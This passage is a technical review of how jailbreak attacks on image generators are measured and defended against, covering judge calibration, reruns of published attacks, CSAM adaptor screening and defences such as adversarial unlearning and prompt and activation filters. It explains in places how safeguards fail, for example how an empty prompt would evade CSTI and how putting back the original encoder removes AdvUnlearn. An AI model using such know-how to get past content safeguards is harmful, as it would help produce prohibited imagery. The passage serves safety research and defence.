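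In one experiment, researchers gave a language model 100 harmful prompts and varied its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. The average success rate on a single try hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but how success was spread across the prompts changed a great deal. An attacker who keeps trying can therefore get quite different results from two settings with the same single-try rate.

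Chouldechova and colleagues also distinguish the judge from the rule it stands in for. The rule might be a company's policy as an expert would apply it. The experiment measures which outputs the judge flags, but the conclusion is meant to be about which outputs break the rule, so someone has to check how well the judge's decisions match the rule.

### Checking the judge against people

*RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) reports a detailed check of this kind for image generators, using human labels for about 1,300 images from several generators. The researchers work for White Circle, a company that sells AI security, and members of their team labelled the images. For images with repeated labels, three or four people independently marked each one as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation. Only explicit violations counted as successes.

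The labellers had little guidance and often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of pairs of labels that agree and $P_e$ is the share that would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For nudity, it was between 0.46 and 0.57, depending on the generator. On DALL·E 3 images, it was 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hateful content. If people used the three labels equally often, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two labellers agreed on 67% of images, and 0.24 would mean 49%. The team therefore compared attacks only on female nudity, which all the services prohibit.

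They then tested automated judges against these labels. Precision is the share of flagged images that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that the judge flags. Each cell in the table gives precision, then recall, for nudity. Gemini 2.5 Flash used written criteria, which the team had revised in small trials and then left unchanged. Earlier studies had used the other four judges.

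| Judge | DALL·E 3 | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana 2 | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.56 / 0.91 | 0.51 / 0.73 |
| InternVL2 | 0.35 / 0.79 | 0.33 / 0.95 | 0.29 / 0.95 | 0.19 / 0.88 |
| NudeNet | 0.67 / 0.08 | 0.71 / 0.24 | 0.17 / 0.05 | 0.60 / 0.12 |
| CLIP-NSFW | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.63 / 0.57 | 0.28 / 0.77 | 0.23 / 0.27 |
| Q16 | 0.27 / 0.57 | 0.80 / 0.19 | 0.22 / 0.09 | 0.16 / 0.81 |

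If Gemini flags 100 images from DALL·E 3 with a precision of 0.67, about 67 are real violations. These make up 70% of all the violations, so the total is about $67/0.70\approx 96$. Gemini has wrongly flagged about 33 harmless images and missed about 29 real violations, but its count of 100 is nearly right because the two errors almost cancel.

More generally,

$$\frac{\text{images flagged}}{\text{violations present}}=\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

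People found explicit violations in 53 of the 189 DALL·E 3 images, or 28%. On the same images, InternVL2 would have given a success rate of about 63%, which is 2.3 times the human figure, and NudeNet about 3%, which is 0.12 times the human figure.

The threshold can matter as much as the choice of judge. The next table shows how Gemini 2.5 Flash performed on 582 images, 216 (37%) of which people had marked as explicit. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

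| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Success rate by this judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 13% |

Moving the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 cuts the measured success rate by two thirds without changing a single image.

A newer or larger model is not always a better judge. At a threshold of 0.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.98 precision but only 0.30 recall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 refused or failed to score over 40% of the images.

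A judge's precision also depends on how common violations are. When they are rare, false alarms can outnumber them even if the false-alarm rate is low. In the first stage of the team's own attack on DALL·E 3, people confirmed 44% of the prompts that Gemini had counted as successes, compared with a precision of 67% in the calibration sample. The recall estimate is probably also too high, because the main nudity sample overrepresented images with high Gemini scores, and missed violations would be among the low-scoring images.

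### Testing earlier attacks again

Kharlapenko and colleagues used the calibrated judge to re-examine attacks that train a language model to write prompts, and found that the models had been learning to satisfy the attacks' own judges. One attack that rewards novelty had a 100% success rate on an open generator according to its own judge, but 0% according to Gemini. The success rate of a reconstruction of the FGPI attack fell from 73% of prompts to 7%.

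A third attack, RPG-RT, had a published success rate of 31% on DALL·E 3. In the new run, 17 of 33 prompts (52%) succeeded when judged by NudeNet, but only 3 of 990 requests (0.3%) produced violations when judged by Gemini. Comparing these rates exaggerates the drop because the first is per prompt and the second is per request. The 3 violations came from at most 3 prompts, so Gemini's rate per prompt is at most 9%, which is still far below 52%.

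Repeated tries help to explain how NudeNet's figure could be so high. RPG-RT made 30 requests per prompt, and one flagged image was enough for a success. If NudeNet wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless images, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success for a prompt is

$$1-(1-f)^{30}$$

This reaches 52% when $f$ is 2.4%, so an error rate that would hardly matter with one image per prompt can account for the entire result.

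All three attacks improved when the researchers used Gemini's scores to train them. RPG-RT's success rate rose from 0.3% to 1.7% of images on DALL·E 3, and the novelty-seeking attack's rose from 0% to 13% on the open generator. A weak judge can therefore overstate an attack's success and also keep it from improving during training.

Other attacks failed for a different reason. SneakyPrompt and two prompt-rewriting methods, PGJ and MACPrompt, succeeded on 92% to 100% of prompts against open models, close to their published rates. On DALL·E 3, all three scored 0%, both when people checked the images and when the methods' own judges did, so poor judging cannot explain the difference. DALL·E 3's safeguards are much stronger than those of the open models, and OpenAI may have strengthened them since the original tests.

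Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that methods with reported success rates of up to about 30% fall to near zero under calibrated evaluation. They attribute the high published figures to bad judges, attackers that exploit those judges, and reliance on human-written starting prompts. Their conclusion seems broadly right for current services, but the reruns are weaker evidence of why the original figures were high. They had to rebuild some attacks, including FGPI, without the original code or prompts. FGPI's published rate of 86% on DALL·E 3 is the highest they cite, but their own results for it come from an open model.

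### Tightening the filter

To separate the filter's effect from the generator's, the team ran an open FLUX.2 model behind OpenAI's moderation classifier. They changed only the score above which the classifier blocks sexual content, from a permissive 0.85 to a strict 0.05.

After training with Gemini's scores, the novelty-seeking attack produced violations in 13% of images at the permissive setting, and the FGPI-style attack in 8.3%. The same trained attackers produced none at the strict setting. Training them at the strict setting from the start also gave 0%, probably because there were too few successes to learn from. In the data collected for the FGPI-style attack, 1,444 requests yielded 51 successes at the permissive setting, while 1,550 requests yielded only 3 at the strict setting.

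The generator was the same throughout, so a success rate measured behind a loose filter is a poor guide to the rate behind a strict one. The FGPI-style test used 75 prompts with five rewrites each, or 375 images. If these were independent and none were violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.8%, which a patient attacker could exploit.

### What RISE achieved

The paper's own attack, also called RISE, evolves general strategies for writing prompts instead of improving individual prompts. It makes three images per prompt and counts the prompt as a success if any of them is a violation. The first stage uses 2,500 requests to find strategies, and the second uses 1,500 on the best five. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced nudity in the second stage.

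| Service | According to Gemini | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.4 | 13.3 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.8 | 9.5 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.1 | 3.3 |

The first stage had lower confirmed rates of 5.2%, 5.7% and 1.5%. Leonardo.ai, a fourth service, was much easier to attack, with a rate of 40% in the first stage alone.

These rates are per prompt, while the 1.7% for the improved RPG-RT is per image. RISE's 24.4% on DALL·E 3 corresponds to at least 8.1% of images, so by Gemini's count RISE was still nearly five times as successful as the improved RPG-RT.

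The paper gives no margins of error for these rates. A budget of 1,500 requests allows at most 500 prompts. If those prompts were independent, the 13.3% rate would have a margin of roughly three percentage points. Prompts written with the same five strategies are probably similar, so the real uncertainty is larger. The confirmed rates may also be too low, because people checked only the images Gemini flagged and would not have seen the violations it missed.

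The 13% figure applies only to nudity. For most other categories, the team estimated the true rate by multiplying the success rate Gemini reported by its precision on a labelled sample. On Nano Banana 2, for example, Gemini counted 54.9% of prompts as successes for graphic violence with a precision of 0.38, so the estimated rate is 20.9%. The estimates for hateful content were between 21% and 33% on all three services, while those for self-injury ranged from 0.9% on DALL·E 3 to 47% on Nano Banana 2. A service can evidently be strict about one rule and lax about another, and a single success rate for "unsafe content" would hide those differences. These estimates are less certain than those for nudity because the labellers agreed less often.

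White Circle has a commercial interest in showing that big companies' safeguards can fail, and its staff decided which images counted. Several other AI judges agreed with Gemini on 75% to 84% of the 582 images, which suggests the criteria are not specific to one model. Independent labels would be better evidence. The team plans to release its code and the criteria for three categories, but keep the strategies, final prompts and unsafe images private. It also says it coordinates with affected vendors before publication.

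### Test sets and what they leave out

The choice of prompts affects the success rate too. Gandikota and colleagues used I2P, a common set of 4,703 inappropriate requests. Unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced detectable nudity for 17% of these, but for 85% of the nudity prompts that Komaei Koma and colleagues gave it. A defence tested on all of I2P may therefore have a low failure rate largely because most of the prompts don't lead to nudity in any model.

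I2P and another benchmark, Six-CD, consist of text prompts, so they can test how a model responds to written requests but not to learned embeddings or chosen noise. Generating only one image per prompt can also miss failures, as the tests of the same prompts with other seeds showed.

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that covers all three kinds of input. It tests three erasure methods, ESD, UCE and RECELER, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten everyday classes, such as airplanes. RECELER trains against adversarial prompts. For each class, five simple phrasings with 30 seeds each give 150 images. Three harder tests then use Ring-A-Bell, textual inversion and DDIM inversion.

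The measure is the concept reproduction rate, the percentage of generated images in which an object detector finds the erased object. The table gives the rates for text.

| Model | Plain prompts | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| ESD | 26.5 | 66.7 |
| UCE | 18.5 | 36.9 |
| RECELER | 15.0 | 14.8 |

Attacks using learned words or inverted noise had a success rate above 90% against erasure methods without adversarial training. In both cases the attacker had the erased model's weights, and the noise attack used an empty prompt. Weng and colleagues conclude that erasure disrupts the link between text and image more than it removes the concept.

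That fits the earlier results for learned words. The results for inverted noise are weaker evidence because the noise may encode the picture, and because the target images come from the unedited model, as in *TINA+*.

The benchmark's black-box tests assume more access than most customers have. The attacker computes the word or noise on the unedited model and does not need the erased model's weights. But the attacker must still enter that word or noise into the erased model, which closed services do not allow. The benchmark also leaves out prompt and image filters, and because it tests ten everyday classes, its results do not measure how well a method erases nudity or a painter's style.

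Success rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare even for the same erasure method. With plain prompts, objects erased by ESD reappeared in 26.5% of images in one study but in 0.2% in the experiments by Pham and colleagues. The two studies tested different objects, and one used a detector that can find an object anywhere in the image while the other used a classifier that labels the image as a whole. Either difference could account for much of the gap.

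### Auditing a model without generating images

Testers cannot measure an attack success rate for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the usual way. According to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026), even attempting to generate it is unlawful in several jurisdictions, including the United States, whatever the tester's intent and whether or not the attempt succeeds. Yet the need for testing is growing. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received over 1.5 million reports of such material in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024, according to a July 2026 WebWire press release, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*.

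The researchers, from MIT, Boston University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, looked for a way to detect one source of the problem without producing any images. Users of open models often share LoRA adaptors, small files that specialise a generator in a subject or style. An adaptor leaves each original weight matrix $W$ alone and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

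An adaptor might make a model better at watercolours of churches. Offenders use the same technique to specialise models for CSAM, and the small files are easy to exchange. Platforms that host adaptors need to identify the ones made for CSAM before other people download them.

The method, called Gaussian probing, attaches the adaptor to its generator and feeds in random noise without a prompt. It runs the denoiser and records the activations at chosen layers, but never decodes the result into an image. For $m$ random noises $\nu_j$ and $T$ denoising steps, the simplest version averages the recorded activations $H$:

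$$\Phi(\Delta)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j)$$

$\Delta$ is the adaptor, and $\Phi(\Delta)$ is a list of numbers describing the specialised model's internal behaviour. A simple classifier learns from adaptors whose purpose is known. If adaptors trained on similar content change the activations in similar ways, the classifier can recognise the purpose of a new one.

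Some related methods optimise the probe inputs to make the classification easier. Suriyakumar and colleagues chose not to, because an optimised probe might make the model generate CSAM, and optimising it might count as intent to generate CSAM. Input optimisation is therefore legally risky here, even as a safety test.

They first tried the method on legal material, training 1,000 adaptors on ordinary images and 1,000 on adult pornography for each of three generators: Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev. To check that the classifier was detecting the kind of content and not a particular dataset, they also tested whether it could tell apart adaptors trained on two ordinary datasets, or on two pornographic ones. It did little better than chance for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, as they had hoped, but for SDXL it seems to have relied partly on the dataset.

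For the main test, authorised organisations kept control of the CSAM adaptors, and the researchers never possessed them or the underlying images. Gaussian probing identified all 18 adaptors for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for SDXL and all 74 for FLUX. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary adaptors for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and 4.2% for FLUX, where security and computing limits had reduced the number of probes from 512 to 4. It also flagged some adult-content adaptors, which may be false positives or CSAM adaptors that nobody had noticed.

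WebWire describes the method as 100% accurate, but that figure is its recall in a small sample and leaves out false alarms. Detecting all 18 of 18 adaptors is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 85%; for 34 and 74 adaptors, the lower limits are 92% and 96%. The researchers say the results show that the categories can be separated under current data conditions, and they do not claim near-perfect detection in practice.

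False alarms could be a serious problem on a large platform. If 100 of 100,000 uploaded adaptors were specialised for CSAM, and the method found them all but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would flag about 1,100 adaptors, of which only 9% would be real cases. A reviewer can't settle the doubtful cases by generating images, so the platform would have to rely on other evidence, such as the adaptor's description and the uploader's history. The method would still have narrowed the search from 100,000 files to about 1,100.

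*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) proposes screening adaptors without running the generator. The method takes the leading singular vector of each layer's weight change, which is the change's main direction, and combines these vectors into one description of the adaptor. This needs little computing power and, according to the paper, reveals what subjects adaptors were trained on, across several datasets and base models.

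Gaussian probing estimates whether someone trained an adaptor directly on a certain kind of material. It does not measure attack success rate, which is how often a generator would produce that material under attack. It may also miss a harmful capability that comes from merging several models or was already present in the original generator.

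## Defences and what they cost

Erasure methods such as ESD train on the concept's name and on random noise, so a search can succeed by finding an input the training didn't cover. Adversarial training searches for such inputs as the model learns and trains it to resist them. Other defences leave the weights unchanged and check the prompt, the half-finished picture or the final picture. Each defence has a drawback, which may be worse pictures, more computing time or refusals of harmless requests.

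### Adversarial training as a min–max problem

Mądry and colleagues made image classifiers more robust by training them on the perturbations that an attack found. Applied to a generator with churches erased, the same idea gives the problem

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{u\in A}\; s\big(G_\theta(u)\big)$$

Here $u$ is any input from $A$, the set of inputs the generator could plausibly receive, $G_\theta(u)$ is the picture the model with weights $\theta$ makes from it, and $s$ is the surrogate score for "church". An inner search looks for the input that best brings churches back, and an outer update then changes the weights so that this input no longer produces them. The search has to start again after each update, because other inputs may still produce churches.

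If the inner search always found the true maximum, a low final score would prove that no input in $A$ gets a high score. Real searches take a limited number of steps and usually cover one kind of input, so the trained model may still fail against a different or longer search.

### AdvUnlearn and STEREO

AdvUnlearn, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, searches over prompts. Its inner search puts a learned vector in front of the word "church" and adjusts it until the edited model predicts the same noise as the original model does for "church". This is essentially P4D's objective. Writing $c^*$ for the prompt that the search finds, the outer update minimises

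$$\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c^*)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tilde c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,\tilde c)\rVert^2\right]$$

The first term is ESD's loss, applied to $c^*$ instead of the plain word. The second term, weighted by $\gamma$, keeps the model's predictions for harmless prompts $\tilde c$ close to the original model's. These prompts come from a list of 243 simple requests for photos of objects, from which a language model removed anything related to the erased concept.

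The table shows why AdvUnlearn needs the second term and why it matters which part of the generator it trains. The erased concept is nudity, and the attack is UnlearnDiffAtk. The FID scores are for unrelated prompts, and lower is better.

| Method | Part trained | Attack success (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | | 100 | 16.7 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.2 | 18.2 |
| ESD with adversarial prompts | Denoiser | 43.5 | 26.5 |
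| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | 64.8 | 19.9 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5 | 59.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.1 | 19.3 |

Training the denoiser on adversarial prompts alone made it more robust but spoiled its pictures. Protecting harmless prompts during training restored most of the quality but lost most of the added robustness. Training the text encoder instead gave a much better compromise. Plain ESD on the text encoder had the lowest attack success rates, but its FID of 59.1 means that the model had become bad at drawing almost anything.

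AdvUnlearn did even better on harmless targets. Attacks succeeded 6% of the time for churches, compared with 60% for ESD, and 2% of the time for Van Gogh's style, compared with 36%. FID was also lower than ESD's in both cases. The main drawback was with nudity, where pictures matched their prompts less closely (CLIP score fell from 0.311 to 0.290).

Learned word vectors were harder to defend against. Textual inversion brought back churches for 36% of prompts, Van Gogh for 28% and nudity for 39%. AdvUnlearn's inner search also optimises vectors, but it changes only one prefix position, over 30 steps, while textual inversion learns from several pictures of the target.

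Training is slow because every update requires a new attack. At 79 seconds per update, the 1,000 updates take about 22 hours on one graphics card. A faster version uses the fast gradient sign method to take a single large step in each search, and finishes in under three and a half hours. The attack success rate against it was 29%, compared with 21% against the slower version.

The trained text encoder also works in other generators. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it cut attack success from 96% to 16%, but in DreamShaper, a customised model, only from 90% to 61%. This portability is convenient for developers, but because the denoiser is unchanged and the original CLIP encoder is public, anyone with the weights can easily remove the defence by putting the old encoder back.

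STEREO first alternates between learning a word that revives the concept and erasing that word, which builds up a collection of words that reach the concept in different ways. It then returns to the original model and erases the concept once, using the whole collection and an ordinary anchor concept that helps preserve other content. In Lu and colleagues' tests, STEREO resisted textual inversion far better than ESD but made the model much worse at drawing unrelated objects. *TINA+* still recovered churches by starting from inverted noise.

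### Making the inner search cheaper and the target better

Adversarial training is limited by the quality of its inner search. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, measured how much is lost by taking shortcuts in this search. The exact objective averages the denoiser's error over many noise levels and is too slow to compute at every step. AdvUnlearn instead draws a new random sample at each step, and another method, R.A.C.E., keeps the same sample throughout.

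The researchers ran ten-step searches on models from which ESD had partly erased a concept, then used CLIP to score how well the resulting pictures matched it. The average score was 26.2 with 100 samples in total, 25.0 with ten and 23.8 with one. If the search finds only poor examples of a concept, such as churches, the outer update has little to erase.

The paper's method, S-GRACE, keeps the single sample but adds a reward for vectors whose text embedding resembles that of the erased concept's name. This raised the score to 24.7, almost as high as with ten samples. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the reward and the score both measure similarity in a CLIP model. On the paper's other measure, which compares the pictures with those from the 100-sample search, the reward closed only about a fifth of the gap between one sample and ten.

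S-GRACE trains the text encoder. Let $f$ be the original encoder, $f_\theta$ the one in training, $c$ the word "church", $a$ a vector that the search found, and $b$ a harmless prompt about something similar. Averaged over several examples of $a$ and $b$, the loss is

$$\big[1+\cos\big(f(c),f_\theta(a)\big)\big]+\alpha\big[1-\cos\big(f(a),f_\theta(a)\big)\big]+\beta\,\lVert f(b)-f_\theta(b)\rVert^2$$

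The first term pushes the vector's meaning away from churches. The second stops it from moving further than necessary, so it ends up at something related, perhaps another kind of building. The third keeps the neighbouring prompts where they were. Erasing a concept this way takes four minutes, compared with AdvUnlearn's 22 hours, though the two papers may have used different hardware.

AEGIS, from 2026, changes what erasure steers the model towards as well as how it searches for adversarial inputs. Li and colleagues observed that erasing one word can leave related words partly intact, which an attack can exploit. After ESD had erased "nudity", the model's predictions changed a lot for one close synonym but much less for three looser ones. Similarly, a model that no longer responds to "church" might still draw a recognisable chapel.

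AEGIS therefore learns a vector $c'$ that should lie nearer the centre of the whole family of related words. It adjusts $c'$ until the original model's prediction for it is close to two others: the original model's prediction for the erased word and the edited model's current one. ESD's usual target, written $\tau(c')$, then uses $c'$ in place of the word, and the outer update minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c^*)-\tau(c')\rVert^2\right]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

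where $c^*$ is again an adversarial prompt. The last term protects other content by keeping the weights near their original values, so AEGIS needs no list of harmless prompts. Sometimes that term would pull the weights straight back towards churches. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the erasing term and $g_r$ that of the protecting term. When the two conflict, which means that $g_r\cdot g_e<0$, AEGIS removes the conflicting part:

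$$g_r\leftarrow g_r-\frac{g_r\cdot g_e}{\lVert g_e\rVert^2}\,g_e$$

Changing the target cut UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against ESD from 76% to 26% even without adversarial prompts, and to 6% with them. Li and colleagues give a rate of 65% for AdvUnlearn, which matches the version that trains the denoiser. The version that trains the text encoder had already reduced the rate to 21%, so the comparison with AdvUnlearn is less impressive than the 65% suggests.

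### Training against the noise

All these methods search the text. *Unlearning at the Starting Line*, published in November 2026, keeps the prompt fixed and searches the initial noise. At each round, Komaei Koma and colleagues take the current model and a prompt $p$ that names the erased concept, and run ReNO's search for the noise $z^*$ whose picture earns the highest reward. Since the prompt asks for the erased concept, a picture that matches it well probably shows that concept. The model then takes one training step on

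$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta;p,z^*)+\lambda_r\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The two losses come from whichever erasure method the developer already uses. The search changes only the noise, so the researchers could add it to five methods: ESD, RECELER, EAP, ACE and AGE (another fine-tuning method).

The researchers erased nudity from SD-Turbo and gave each model 200 prompts, first with one fixed seed per prompt and then with 20 seeds. An automatic detector counted the failures. In a separate test, five people labelled 2,000 pictures per model. Each cell in the table gives the number of failures before and after the noise search was added to training.

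| Method | One seed (of 200) | 20 seeds (of 4,000) | Judged by people (of 2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGE | 13 → 15 | 374 → 308 | 167 → 149 |
| EAP | 12 → 14 | 297 → 168 | 141 → 94 |
| RECELER | 44 → 7 | 675 → 65 | 362 → 23 |
| ESD | 32 → 31 | 800 → 343 | 385 → 195 |
| ACE | 27 → 21 | 559 → 206 | 275 → 117 |

Every method improved when tested with 20 seeds, and RECELER's failures fell by 90%. With only one seed, AGE and EAP appeared to get slightly worse and ESD hardly changed. A developer who ran only the one-seed test might have discarded a training method that more than halved ESD's failures.

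The main counts depend on an automatic detector, which is a weakness, but the human labels support them well. People found nudity in 19.3% of the original ESD model's pictures and 9.8% of the new one's, while the detector found it in 20.0% and 8.6%. The detector was also not among the rewards that guided the search, so the models could not directly learn to fool it.

Some of RECELER's improvement came from stopping training earlier. The standard version trained for 800 rounds and the version with the noise search for 300. When the researchers stopped the standard version at 300 rounds too, its failures fell from 675 to 526, so the noise search accounts for the remaining drop to 65. The search also did better than simpler ways of choosing noise. For ESD, it left 343 failures, compared with 412 for the adaptive sampling from *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* and at least 581 for picking the best of several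 random draws.

Noise search still worked on the new models, though less well. The researchers ran ReNO on the finished models and measured the detector's average score for nudity. The search raised the score from 0.09 to 0.61 for the original ESD model, from 0.08 to 0.26 for the new ESD model, and only from 0.02 to 0.05 for the new RECELER model. The new models had been trained against this same search, so a different one might do better. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not guarantee protection against every noise input or against an attacker who adapts to it.

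The paper's average improvement of 33% combines very different results for nudity, artists' styles and objects. For nudity, failures fell by 54% on average. For artists' styles, the rate at which a classifier recognised the erased style fell by 28%, but results varied widely between styles. RECELER's rate fell from 85% to 0% for Impressionism but rose from 1% to 20% for Picasso. For objects, the improvement was only 15% because ordinary erasure had already brought recognition below half a percent, leaving little to improve. ESD's rate for churches was 2.2% both before and after.

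The method barely reduced general image quality, with ESD's FID rising from 24.8 to 25.6. Each noise search took about half a second. Related content suffered substantially only with RECELER. After RECELER had erased one style and the noise search was applied, a classifier recognised the other nine styles only 55% of the time, compared with 87% for the unedited model. Most of that drop occurred before the noise search, when the rate was already 59%.

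Both generators in the study, SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo, make an image in one step, which keeps the inner search fast. With a 50-step generator, each search would be much slower and its gradient less reliable, and nobody knows yet whether the training would still produce gains. Customers of a closed service also benefit from this training, because each of their requests starts from random noise.

### Checking the prompt's embedding

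A service can also leave the generator unchanged and check its inputs. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) builds a prompt filter on the generator's own text encoder. The encoder adds a marker to the end of every prompt. The marker's embedding, a list of 768 numbers, works as a summary of the prompt because it draws on all the words before it. A small three-layer network, trained on about 16,000 harmless and adversarial prompts, uses this embedding to score the prompt as safe or unsafe.

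If a prompt fails, SafeGuider tries removing different combinations of words until the prompt's score is safe and its embedding is still similar to the original's. It then generates an image from the remaining words.

The filter missed 0.01% of sexual prompts made with Ring-A-Bell and 0.46% of those made with P4D, although it was trained on neither. It missed 5.5% of the sexual prompts from I2P, which people wrote in ordinary language. OpenAI's text moderation service missed 91% of the same I2P prompts.

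SafeGuider rarely blocked harmless requests. It flagged 0.15% of ordinary photo captions from one dataset and 0.7% from another, while GuardT2I, an earlier filter, blocked 48% and 73%. But captions are an easy test because few of them come close to the forbidden subject. Blocking nearly all of I2P's sexual prompts may also be too strict. In *DiSCO*, Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues (2026) gave prompts from that category to Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a detector found nudity in only 24.5% of the pictures. That detector misses a lot, so the true share is probably higher, but some of the prompts SafeGuider blocks would have produced harmless pictures.

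Rewriting a flagged prompt is friendlier to users than refusing it, but less safe. On the I2P prompts, SafeGuider's rewriting removed 83% of the nudity that a detector found. Refusing every flagged prompt would have let through only the 5.5% of prompts that the filter missed. Rewriting also added about 12 seconds to an average generation time of 65 seconds.

Qi and colleagues tested SafeGuider against attackers who know how it works, which few of these studies do. Adding extra end markers to the prompt did not help the attackers. A gradient search optimised both to pass the filter and to produce a forbidden picture succeeded for at most 1.84% of prompts. When the search was weighted towards passing the filter, 7.3% of prompts got through, but only about one in seven of those produced nudity. The two goals conflict because the filter and the generator use the same embedding.

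One attack did get past the filter, by replacing the end marker's embedding with one from a harmless prompt. The researchers set this aside because no text corresponds to the result. That seems reasonable, since customers of a closed service cannot enter an embedding, and people who run the model themselves can more easily delete SafeGuider. The researchers also adapted only one gradient attack, which is a more relevant gap. Someone could also use a language model to search for fluent prompts that the filter wrongly classifies as harmless.

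### Stopping a picture before it is finished

A filter can also wait and see what the generator does with the prompt. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, use the fact that ordinary guidance runs the denoiser twice at every step, once with the prompt and once without. Their method, CSTI, records the activations $H$ in one layer during both runs and subtracts them:

$$D_t=H_t^{p}-H_t^{\varnothing}$$

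The difference shows what the prompt contributes to the picture at step $t$. At steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, CSTI computes the average and root mean square of each channel of the layer. A linear classifier uses these numbers to produce a risk score. If the score is too high, generation stops at step 15. Otherwise it continues as normal, so accepted pictures do not change.

The researchers trained each classifier on 144 examples of the forbidden concept and 256 harmless ones, none of them attack prompts. They tested the classifiers on five generators with eight collections of prompts, setting the threshold to block 5% of harmless requests. On average, the classifiers caught 92% to 96% of unsafe prompts, depending on the generator. The lowest result was 78%, for one collection of optimised prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

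With a 5% false-alarm rate, CSTI would stop many harmless requests on a large service. If one request in a thousand is unsafe, then out of a million requests it would catch about 945 of the 1,000 unsafe ones and stop nearly 50,000 harmless ones, so 98% of its interventions would be mistakes. A service could set a stricter threshold for flagging and miss more unsafe requests, or send flagged requests to a slower, more accurate check.

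The false-alarm rate also depends on what people ask for. On 1,600 harmless prompts chosen because they resembled forbidden ones, CSTI wrongly blocked 5.3% with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% with version 3.5. Most other detectors blocked between 14% and 38%. CSTI had first adapted to 200 prompts of this kind, and the comparison does not show how many unsafe prompts it still caught afterwards.

Stopping early saves 61% to 72% of the time needed to generate a blocked picture, an advantage over filters that wait for the finished image. But Li and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows about CSTI. Such an attacker could add CSTI's risk score to the search as a penalty, as Qi and colleagues did with their own filter. An empty prompt would defeat CSTI, because the two runs would be identical and $D_t$ would be zero. The attack in *TINA* uses an empty prompt, although it also requires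 control over the noise.

CSTI cannot work without the paired predictions either. Some fast generators skip guidance altogether, so they would need a different signal.

### Optimising the prompt for safety

DiSCO turns input optimisation into a defence. The service first makes a picture from the user's prompt. If a detector flags it, DiSCO searches for a few words to add to the prompt so that the next picture is safe. A language model proposes the words one token at a time, the generator draws a rough picture for each proposal, and CLIP compares the picture with examples of the generator's own safe and unsafe output. Writing $\phi(x)$ for a picture's CLIP embedding, the score is

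$$J=\frac{1-\lambda}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(x_i^{+})\big)-\frac{\lambda}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R}\cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(x_j^{-})\big)$$

where the $x_i^{+}$ are safe examples and the $x_j^{-}$ unsafe ones. People label just 25 of each for every generator. DiSCO needs no weights or gradients, so a company could put it in front of someone else's closed model.

DiSCO cut the average attack success rate from 32.9% to 18.8% across four attacks, four undefended generators and four defended ones. In relative terms, it helped most when another defence had already greatly reduced the success rate. The average fell from 11.7% to 4.8% for ESD, and from 67.1% to 46.2% for plain Stable Diffusion 1.4.

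These figures need care because the same detector, NudeNet, triggers DiSCO and scores the result. A service could get a measured success rate of zero by withholding every picture that NudeNet flags. DiSCO provides a new picture instead of a refusal, but in many cases that picture is still unsafe. Unsafe pictures that NudeNet misses never trigger DiSCO, and NudeNet was one of the weak judges in Kharlapenko and colleagues' tests.

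Most of DiSCO's benefit may not come from its search. The researchers took 340 prompts whose first picture was unsafe. When they added random words, 73% of the new pictures were still unsafe, compared with 63% when DiSCO chose the words. The improvement from random words was therefore nearly three quarters as large as the improvement from DiSCO's.

DiSCO's search generates 180 rough images and takes 72 to 140 seconds for each flagged prompt. On Flux, it takes about 190 times as long as generating a single image. For harmless prompts that the detector doesn't flag, the only added computation is the detector itself. If DiSCO processed every prompt, CLIP score would fall by about 5%. The words it adds occasionally introduce something irrelevant, such as one of the Minions from the animated films.

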